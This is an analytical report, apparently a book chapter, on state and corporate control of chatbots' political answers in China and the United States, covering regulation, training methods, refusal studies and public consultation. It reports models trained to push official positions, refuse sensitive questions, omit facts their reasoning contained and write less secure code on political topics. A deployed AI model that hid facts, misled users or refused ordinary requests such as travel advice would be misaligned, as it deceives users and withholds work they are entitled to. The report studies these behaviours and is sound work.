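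There is a serious case for this position. A chatbot can talk privately with millions of people, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuade better than human experts. Given how quickly xAI changed Grok's politics, a government might reasonably refuse to leave that persuasive power to company owners. China has also published its thresholds, and its cap on refusals protects users from models that refuse too often to be useful.

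Critics can reply that terrorism and fraud threaten citizens, while damage to the nation's image mainly threatens officials. Citizens also need accurate information about their government's actions to judge it and to decide whether it should have this power over chatbots.

### Training a model on official positions

Chinese companies publish little about how they train models to meet these requirements. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Minzu University of China describe one possible method in detail. They set out to make a model consistent with what they call China's mainstream values on sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity.

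They took a version of Llama 3 adapted to Chinese and continued its pretraining on 33.7 gigabytes of text, including official news, government websites, policies and books. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers, some from foreign ministry briefings, and on false or unacceptable statements paired with rebuttals. In one pair, the statement that Pakistan is neutral on Taiwan is followed by the rebuttal that Pakistan firmly supports the One-China principle.

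The last stage used three other models. An "attacker" wrote provocative questions about sensitive subjects, an "actor" answered them in line with the desired values, and a "critic" removed answers that were evasive, incomplete or off-message. This produced 64,238 training examples.

Gao and colleagues tested the result on 174 questions. An AI grader gave 5 points for an answer fully in line with mainstream Chinese values, 3 for a neutral one, 1 for a contrary or false one, and 0 for no answer. The table shows average scores.

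| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.86 | 2.10 |
| GLM-4-9B | 3.91 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.21 | 3.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after the last stage | 4.86 | 4.87 |
| The researchers' model before the last stage | 3.72 | 2.06 |
| The researchers' finished model | 4.80 | 4.59 |

Before the last stage, the model had been trained on official text, but its English answers were no closer to the desired values than GPT-4o's. Training on the generated examples then more than doubled its English score. The grader was a small Qwen model, which may give higher scores to answers in Qwen's style, but its scores exactly matched human scores about 87 percent of the time.

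On this scale, the balanced answers that OpenAI wants on contested topics would score 3 out of 5. A refusal gets the lowest score, whereas the national standard requires models to refuse some questions. One research group chose these scores, so they don't show how Alibaba or DeepSeek scores its own models.

### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media. They put each question to nearly every model in 100 separate conversations. The table shows how often the Chinese models refused when asked in Chinese.

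| Model | Year tested | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |

The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. Baichuan and ChatGLM were within that range, at about 8 percent.

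Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question's premise. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist. Other answers left out the main point, and an account of internet regulation never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That may be an ordinary mistake by a model trained on little text about Liu, but censorship would be part of the reason Chinese text rarely mentions him.

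Pan and Xu also looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss or whose official version is well known. The gap in refusals was much smaller on these. If the Chinese models were only weaker or generally more cautious, they should have refused these questions about as often as the sensitive ones. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect. That fits a regulatory explanation, although ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate.

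Pan and Xu acknowledge that the study can't prove the rules caused the refusals, because it compares models at particular moments and the models differ in many other ways. But the study meets much of the standard for a charge of censorship, because the models answer comparable questions that the state doesn't object to, and a published regulation bans the kind of content they withhold.

### Filters and trained behaviour

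A Chinese chatbot can also delete an answer after the model has written it. When Pan and Xu tried the apps by hand, Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a change of subject and then erasing the whole conversation. They also note that users who repeatedly ask sensitive questions might have their accounts suspended. TC260's 2024 rules called for measures such as suspension if a user entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set its own limits.

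Researchers can test a model without the company's filters by downloading its weights and running them on their own computers. R1dacted, a study summarised by CEIAS, did this with DeepSeek-R1 and found that the censorship remained. Another study, by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's written reasoning that its final answers omitted or reworded. Gaps in the training text can't explain those omissions, because the model had already produced the facts.

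The trained behaviour can also spread to subjects that the rules don't cover. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from food to press freedom. An AI grader, Claude, scored how far each answer replaced the country asked about with China or its official positions. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 did this in about one answer in three and DeepSeek V3.2 in about one in four. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia but soon praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

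Whether a country was friendly or hostile to China made little difference to the models' replies. The topic mattered far more, which suggests that the models had learned to associate subjects such as human rights and political opposition with a particular kind of reply. Questions about Taiwan were an exception, because they often triggered official wording whatever the topic. For example, Qwen 3.5 began its answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine by saying that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China".

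CEIAS sent its questions through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host the models. Some hosts may add their own system prompts, so training might not account for every diversion. CEIAS also asked each model each question only once per language. Qwen and Zhipu's GLM-5 diverted much less often than the other two. Like Bladon and Bent's results, this suggests that the law alone doesn't determine how a model answers.

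### The language of the question

CEIAS later repeated the experiment in Mandarin. The table shows how often content about China substantially displaced the answer on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The United States government found a similar difference in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, which measured the share of Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. An earlier Kimi model agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Pan and Xu also found more refusals in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

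Not every test shows a language effect. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested with more than 100 prompts, gave almost the same refusals and official lines in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. If the testers used the public apps, filters that work in every language could explain why their results differ from CEIAS's.

The 2025 standard, unlike the 2024 version, calls for companies' question banks to cover every language their service supports. In principle, this should bring English answers closer to Chinese ones. But Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, both released after the standard took effect, still answered far more freely in English. Companies may write most of their questions in Chinese, since the standard sets no minimum for each language.

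Training text probably adds to the difference. Chinese censors have removed so much that a model trained on what remains can learn the official account by default. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of this in every model it evaluated, based on a classifier that distinguished sanitised Chinese text from other text with 91 percent accuracy. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in an open dataset that developers use for training. American models can therefore absorb some official Chinese positions too, though Fortune notes that neither this study nor related evidence shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated the models.

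### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

That ratio can make the behaviour sound more common than it was. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 followed such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese answers in one of the datasets. Pan and Xu's much higher refusal rates measure something else, because a model that refuses to answer may not repeat any narrative.

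CAISI was also not a neutral evaluator. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But Pan and Xu, who work at American universities rather than for the government, reached a similar conclusion.

### Removing the trained behaviour

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the model further. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 named after the year of American independence. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 topics that China censors, collected some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model to give factual answers. In the company's own tests, R1 1776 answered questions that the original had avoided, and its scores in mathematics and reasoning barely changed.

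The result is plausible because Gao and colleagues moved Qwen a long way towards official positions with a similar amount of data. But Perplexity tested R1 1776 on the kinds of topics it had used in training. These tests would not necessarily show whether the model had lost less obvious habits, such as reciting Chinese foreign policy when asked about press freedom in another country.

A company can also train a second model on a Chinese model's answers, a method called distillation. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT trained a smaller model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the smaller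 model answered that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

CTGT concluded that the censorship had not carried over, but it tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why. It designed the smaller model for financial work, so the training answers may have contained little about Chinese politics. The result is also weak evidence about models that companies build directly from the Chinese weights, because those models keep everything the original learned unless further training changes it.

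### Chinese models in foreign products

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't prevent a Chinese developer from releasing an uncensored model abroad. But because the standard tests the model's raw output, developers build much of the required censorship into the weights. If a developer publishes the same weights worldwide, foreign users get that censorship too. The developer could train a separate version for them, at extra cost.

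Many American companies already use these weights. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It could replace most of them fairly easily, but estimates that replacing one would take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely the models are used.

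These numbers come from an investigation by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their finding that Chinese models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, while its training and behaviour remain. Someone who gets a strange answer from a travel app may not know that a Chinese model wrote it.

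Most customers will never ask a company's chatbot about Tiananmen Square, but sensitive subjects can come up in ordinary requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, perhaps because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. The effects may extend beyond text about politics. CEIAS cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time, and that mentioning a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50 percent.

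In August 2026, the committees asked DoorDash for documents. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese industry experts who called the request politically driven. They argued that American politicians feared losing their country's technological lead and would raise costs for companies and consumers. The complaint has some merit, since the committees also want American developers to win back this market, but that motive doesn't cast doubt on the measured refusals.

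A company can test its own product for the risk instead of relying on either government. Pan and Xu have published their 145 questions as a benchmark, and a travel company could add its own about Taiwan, Tibet and Hong Kong. It would need to ask the questions in every language its customers use, since GLM-5 rarely failed in English but failed most of the time in Mandarin.

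## Government pressure in the United States

No federal law specifies what American companies' chatbots should say about politics. Since July 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has instead tried to influence the companies by setting conditions for the models that federal agencies buy and by proposing to treat undisclosed political aims in any company's model as consumer deception.

### The order on government purchases

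Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". An executive order is an instruction from the president to the government, so this one binds agencies directly and affects developers only if they want to sell to agencies.

Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless the user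 asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The order gives three examples of what Trump wanted to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and America's founders in its images, which matches what Google's Gemini did in 2024. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third gave the answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

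Vendors can meet the requirement to be open about a model's ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt, specification or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding its weights. If a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The White House added that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" sold privately.

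### From principles to contract terms

That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, told agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable (Vought, 2025). The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), also covers models that agencies buy through resellers or inside other software. It exempts national security systems, free open-source models, and AI that contractors use incidentally for their own paperwork. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

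Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a summary of how the model works and how it performed in tests, and a way for users to complain about answers that violate the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, including a process for staff to report such answers.

An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, can also ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. Vought suggests testing with pairs of prompts on political topics, as Anthropic does. Agencies can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one. The answer could reveal training to meet China's censorship requirements, but also changes made for California or Colorado.

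The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, shows how one agency applies the memorandum. It contains a clause for AI contracts under which a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. For example, if the department buys a chatbot to answer the public's questions, the chatbot should not promote either side when asked whether the country should build more nuclear power stations, but it can make the case against nuclear power if the user explicitly asks. OpenAI's objectivity default works in much the same way.

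The contractor has to test for slant, using paired prompts where feasible, and check at least once a year that the system still complies. It must also give advance written notice of changes likely to affect the model's neutrality. If the department finds a material slant, the contractor has to correct it at its own expense. A contractor that fails to can lose payments, get a bad performance record or have its contract terminated. The clause extends to subcontractors, but not to the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories. The department said applying the policy to research was too complex and promised further guidance.

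### The FTC's theory of deception

On the day OMB issued its memorandum, Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14365, on state regulation of AI. In it, he directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to address state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, which its commissioners had approved 2–0. Unlike the purchasing rules, the statement concerns companies that sell AI to anyone.

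Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, meaning those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC first argues that AI companies have claimed, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim to do what users ask for or expect, faithfully and accurately, within technical limits. Its evidence includes advertising, such as xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking".

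The FTC then argues that consumers reasonably believe these promises. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC cites data suggesting that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90 percent of the time. If a company deliberately steers the answers towards some other goal without telling users, those users get a worse product than they were promised and may rely on it. The FTC concludes that such steering is probably deceptive.

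Under the theory, companies may still balance accuracy against goals such as brevity, and users can still ask for fiction. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) generally don't raise the same concern, because they come from technical limitations rather than a hidden objective.

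The FTC's examples of suspect steering include changing answers to advance an ideology, to avoid liability under state law, or in response to political or public pressure. Read literally, the last example would cover a company that quietly moved its model to the right to please the White House.

### Colorado's law and the disclosure route

The FTC singles out a Colorado law, revised in May 2026, on automated systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It can make developers share liability when a customer's use of their system leads to unlawful discrimination, and the FTC argues that this gives them a reason to distort the system's output. The FTC also argues that complying with a state law does not excuse deception, and that federal law overrides any state law that requires deception.

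The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) gives an example that complicates this argument. A LinkedIn algorithm recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, even though they were not better qualified. Correcting the algorithm could make its recommendations both fairer and more accurate. In other cases, reducing a gap between groups might make predictions less accurate, and the FTC's argument would be stronger. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of treating every attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy.

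Colorado's law has little to do with what chatbots say about politics, because it excludes systems not intended for the decisions it covers. It would not normally apply to a chatbot's answer about the minimum wage, for example. The FTC's theory could still apply to that answer, because it covers undisclosed ideological objectives whether or not a state law is involved.

A company could avoid the problem by telling users what it is doing. A passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) requires the company to make clear that it is prioritising objectives other than those users requested or would expect. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that the notice can't be buried in the terms of service and must be more prominent and persistent the more those objectives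 conflict with what users expect. OpenAI's published Model Spec could help the company sell to agencies under the 2025 order but fail to satisfy the FTC, because few ChatGPT users will ever read it.

The comment period for the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July 2026. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have finalised it since. Even a final version would carry limited weight because, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out, a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give.

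### The case for government action

The simplest argument for the purchasing rules is that the government is a customer. A bank can insist that its help-desk chatbot stay out of politics, and an agency that serves voters of every party has even more reason to. Three digital rights groups that oppose the FTC's proposal accept this to some extent. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) write that the 2025 order "may well be permissible" for the government's own purchases.

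Supporters can also point out that most tests find leading chatbots lean left, and that both Democrats and Republicans perceive the lean. Users can't see the training that produced an answer, so they can't easily correct for a slant. If a company advertises objectivity and secretly trains for something else, it is reasonable to treat this like any other false claim about a product.

The FTC has already acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, including DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". In comments to the FTC, Sayyed (2026) agrees with the commission that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. The proposal doesn't ban any opinion outright, because a company could keep a progressive or conservative model as long as it told its users plainly about the slant.

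In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance made a broader argument about accountability and asked whom the machines answer to. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) reports that he called the creators of virtually every powerful model, with the possible exception of Elon Musk, extremely progressive and extremely secular. He said that without accountability to the public, they will "embed their worldview into every search, every chat".

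That is a fair question, since a few unelected companies answer political questions for much of the public. Vance's example was weaker. He said that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender, but gave no details that would let anyone check the story. Even if accurate, the story concerns one piece of software and doesn't show how Claude discusses politics.

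Vance also said that AI threatens Americans' right to free speech. The First Amendment protects that right only against the government, so a private company's chatbot that gives slanted answers may mislead its users but doesn't violate their constitutional rights. The amendment also limits what the government can do about those answers.

### First Amendment objections

The ACLU argues that a developer makes editorial decisions when it chooses what its model should say, much as a newspaper does when it chooses what to print. It cites OpenAI's Model Spec as an example. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media companies engage in protected expression when they decide which posts to display and how. The Court added that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression that it thinks is biased. The ACLU says the FTC is trying to do this.

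*Moody* concerned posts written by people, so applying it to text that a model generates requires a further argument. That argument is easy to make when a company has published a rule and trained the model to follow it, but harder when a slant is a side effect of training that nobody at the company noticed, because it is unclear whose editorial judgement the answer expresses. Users also have rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners point out that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive information, including information that the government considers false.

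The groups ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would declare that newspapers promise the truth, that readers believe them, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent warning. Most Americans would call that censorship. The FTC could reply that readers know newspapers have editorial lines, whereas chatbot companies advertise neutral tools. But the groups note that the FTC cites no survey of what chatbot users expect, and that the companies in its own advertising examples promise different things. xAI offers "unfiltered answers", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be safe as well as accurate.

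Requiring disclosure raises a separate problem. Courts generally let the government require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products, such as ingredients. A notice that a model puts ideology ahead of accuracy would be closer to an admission of fault, and many companies would dispute it. Anthropic, for example, could say that it trains Claude to describe both sides of the abortion debate because this is the most accurate way to describe a disagreement about values.

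The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners suggest that a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might be constitutional, because the text already exists and publishing it does not force a company to describe its motives. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some openness about system prompts. Such a law would have exposed several of xAI's 2025 edits to Grok's system prompt, but not any retraining.

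The ACLU accepts some regulation of AI. It distinguishes speech, such as an answer about immigration, from conduct, such as rejecting a job applicant. On this view, states can ban discrimination by hiring software, and the FTC can punish false advertising, but neither can dictate a chatbot's political answers.

### Authority, vagueness and informal pressure

Some critics doubt that the FTC has the power it claims. A policy statement can explain how an agency understands the law, but it can't by itself create new duties or cancel a state law. In 2008, the Federal Communications Commission tried to enforce the principles in its 2005 policy statement on internet access against the cable company Comcast, and a federal court threw out the order two years later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners accept that the FTC could still sue a company for deception and let a court test its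 theory.

Some people who share the administration's dislike of state AI laws have also objected. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees that a patchwork of state rules would burden companies, which generally can't build fifty versions of the same model. It cites a count of more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws across the country. But it calls for Congress to write a national framework and opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC.

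Steering is hard to define, and the FTC concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC's proposal misunderstands how companies build AI systems. A company has no accurate, unsteered model to go back to, because turning a base model into a useful assistant requires choices about what a good answer looks like.

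A vague rule can influence companies even if the government never enforces it. An FTC investigation is expensive, so a company might change its model to avoid one, and then no court would decide whether the FTC was right. Americans call this informal pressure "jawboning". The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners think it is more dangerous because the administration treats companies unequally. They write that the FTC took no action against xAI after its changes to Grok, and that the Defense Department awarded the company a $200 million contract shortly after Grok's antisemitic posts. In February 2026, by contrast, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology.

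The comparison is suggestive, but Trump's dispute with Anthropic was largely about the company's restrictions on military use, not Claude's answers to political questions. By then Anthropic had published test results in which Claude was about as even-handed as Grok. If Trump meant his description to cover Claude as well as the company, those results did not prevent the criticism.

### Checking for neutrality

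The federal texts define a breach in different ways, which affects what an investigator would have to prove.

| Text | What counts as a breach | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | A developer intentionally builds in a partisan judgement that users neither requested nor can readily discover | Instructions, training data or testimony from staff |
| Energy Department clause | The system systematically favours or disfavours a party, ideology or viewpoint by default | Tests of the model's answers |
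| FTC proposal | A company steers answers towards an objective users wouldn't expect, without adequate notice | A deliberate design choice and proof of what consumers expect |

The order bans encoded judgements only if they are intentional. Much of the slant researchers have measured may be an accidental side effect of training. A developer whose model leans strongly left could therefore truthfully tell an agency that nobody intended it to. The Energy Department's clause also covers accidental slant, and compliance is easier to check because the department can test the model itself.

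The clause doesn't set a pass mark, however, and whether a contracting officer approves a model could depend on which test the contract specifies. GPT-5.5 did well on paired prompts but mostly argued one side when the Washington Post asked it direct questions. China's standard at least gives companies numerical thresholds. An American agency could do the same for its own purchases by publishing its questions, grader and pass mark in advance. Vendors would then know what they had to meet, though the agency would also be deciding in detail what neutrality means.

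The two principles can also conflict, because "any viewpoint" includes false ones. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, but that answer disfavours the view that Trump won. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners note that the White House has described that election as stolen, so a contractor may worry about how an official would judge the correct answer. They raise the same concern about future administrations, which could use the FTC's theory to punish answers about climate science or American history.

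### The judgement inside the rule

Executive Order 14319 bans partisan judgements but makes some of its own. Its definition of DEI includes the suppression of facts about race or sex, which people of any party could oppose, but also the "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order gives no examples of right-wing dogma.

Suppose a user asks an agency's chatbot why Black families have less wealth on average than white families. A balanced answer might mention past discrimination in housing, differences in education and family structure, and the argument that institutions still disadvantage Black people, which is a claim about systemic racism. The order does not specify whether "incorporation" covers any use of that concept or only answers that treat it as settled truth. Under the first reading, the chatbot would have to leave out one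 side of a contested topic. The second reading is much closer to ordinary neutrality.

A defender of the order can say that it names progressive ideas because the known failures and most of the measured slant were on that side, and that "such as" makes DEI only an example. Two later documents support this more neutral reading. Vought restated the principle without mentioning DEI, and the Energy Department's clause protects every party and ideology equally. But the FTC's proposal moved back towards naming one side's ideas. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners, it warns against training a model to correct "historical injustices" and against objectives such as "so-called 'equity'".

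Even the Energy Department's wording reflects a judgement that a good assistant doesn't take sides unless asked. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen the same default, but people who want an assistant to state its conclusions would disagree with it. The clause makes that default mandatory for every model it covers.

### Whether companies changed their models

There is little public evidence that these measures have changed models' political answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of the 2025 order, and OMB later told agencies they could request documents of this kind. The timing is consistent with a response to the government, but both companies had been working on the problem since 2024, and Meta had also announced its attempt to correct a left lean before the order.

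Later tests don't show that the order ended the lean. The Post's results for GPT-5.5 came 11 months after Trump signed the order. In October 2026, a newer OpenAI model still recommended mostly Democrats when researchers demanded a name. These tests used versions sold through the API, and agencies may get something different. A vendor could meet a contract's terms by adding a system prompt for government customers, without changing the public chatbot.

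Companies can also respond to the FTC by changing what they say about their models. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies consider whether their public claims about accuracy match what they train their models to do, and whether they have recorded their reasons for steering. Dropping the word "objective" from an advertisement, for example, would be much cheaper than retraining a model.

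The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners cite Meta as evidence that informal pressure works. In 2025 the FTC invited complaints about censorship by technology companies, and the groups say that Meta later loosened its rules on social media posts. But Meta announced the change in January, a month before the FTC's request, so the request can't have caused it. Meta may have been anticipating what the new administration wanted, which would still be a response to political pressure. The example also concerns users' posts rather than a language model's answers.

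## Public consultation on target values

Owners and officials can change what a chatbot tells people about politics without asking them first. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 members of the public how their models should behave, and university researchers have run larger studies. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes an earlier pilot in which Americans ranked the risks of AI but did not discuss how a chatbot should answer.

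### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic ran the first full trial in 2023 with a research organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, they asked American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They wanted a sample that matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but they admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people who hadn't done so had submitted confused statements in pilots. This screening left out many of the people who knew least about the technology.

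The 1,002 participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates and anything it considered hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275.

Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in the research paper of the same title, scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

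Score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If everyone in one group supports a statement but only half of the other group does, it scores 0.5, so a large group cannot easily impose a rule on a small one. The cut-off for the final constitution was 0.723, so a statement with 85 percent support in both groups would narrowly miss it (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225). The researchers set the cut-off by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, rather than by deciding how much agreement was enough.

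A rule this strict excludes most political disagreements. One rejected statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The finished constitution instead included an instruction to prefer "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides". Participants endorsed balance without settling what a balanced answer about, for example, abortion would contain.

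Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions tested and did equally well in language and mathematics. The two models' political leanings were similar, with both answering opinion polls slightly more like liberals than conservatives. The public model's answers matched those of every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining more often to give an opinion. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

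This suggests that the lean came from something the two models shared, such as their pretraining or the human ratings of helpfulness. But the comparison is a weak test of what a public constitution can do, because Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models and later called this a likely mistake. Few of those prompts may have been relevant to some of the public's principles. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

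### OpenAI's collective alignment study

In August 2025, OpenAI published an international consultation, which followed pilot studies of similar size. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained each ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about the best response, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

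OpenAI compared these rankings with its specification (the Spec) by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to it. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, random ranking would give 50 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained the model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from what the Spec requires. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

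OpenAI looked for views that participants shared and turned them into proposed edits to its Model Spec. In one method, a reasoning model found disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. OpenAI staff then decided which proposals to accept.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) quotes OpenAI's wording for one accepted change. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of topic, politician or party. The change made it clearer that a model may write a campaign speech for a named candidate.

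Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass individual targeting. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* still bans individualised campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them. The company had a good reason, since someone judging a single letter cannot see how ten million of them would affect an election. But this was a political question, and the company's view prevailed over that of many participants.

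In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment.

### Ratings from many countries

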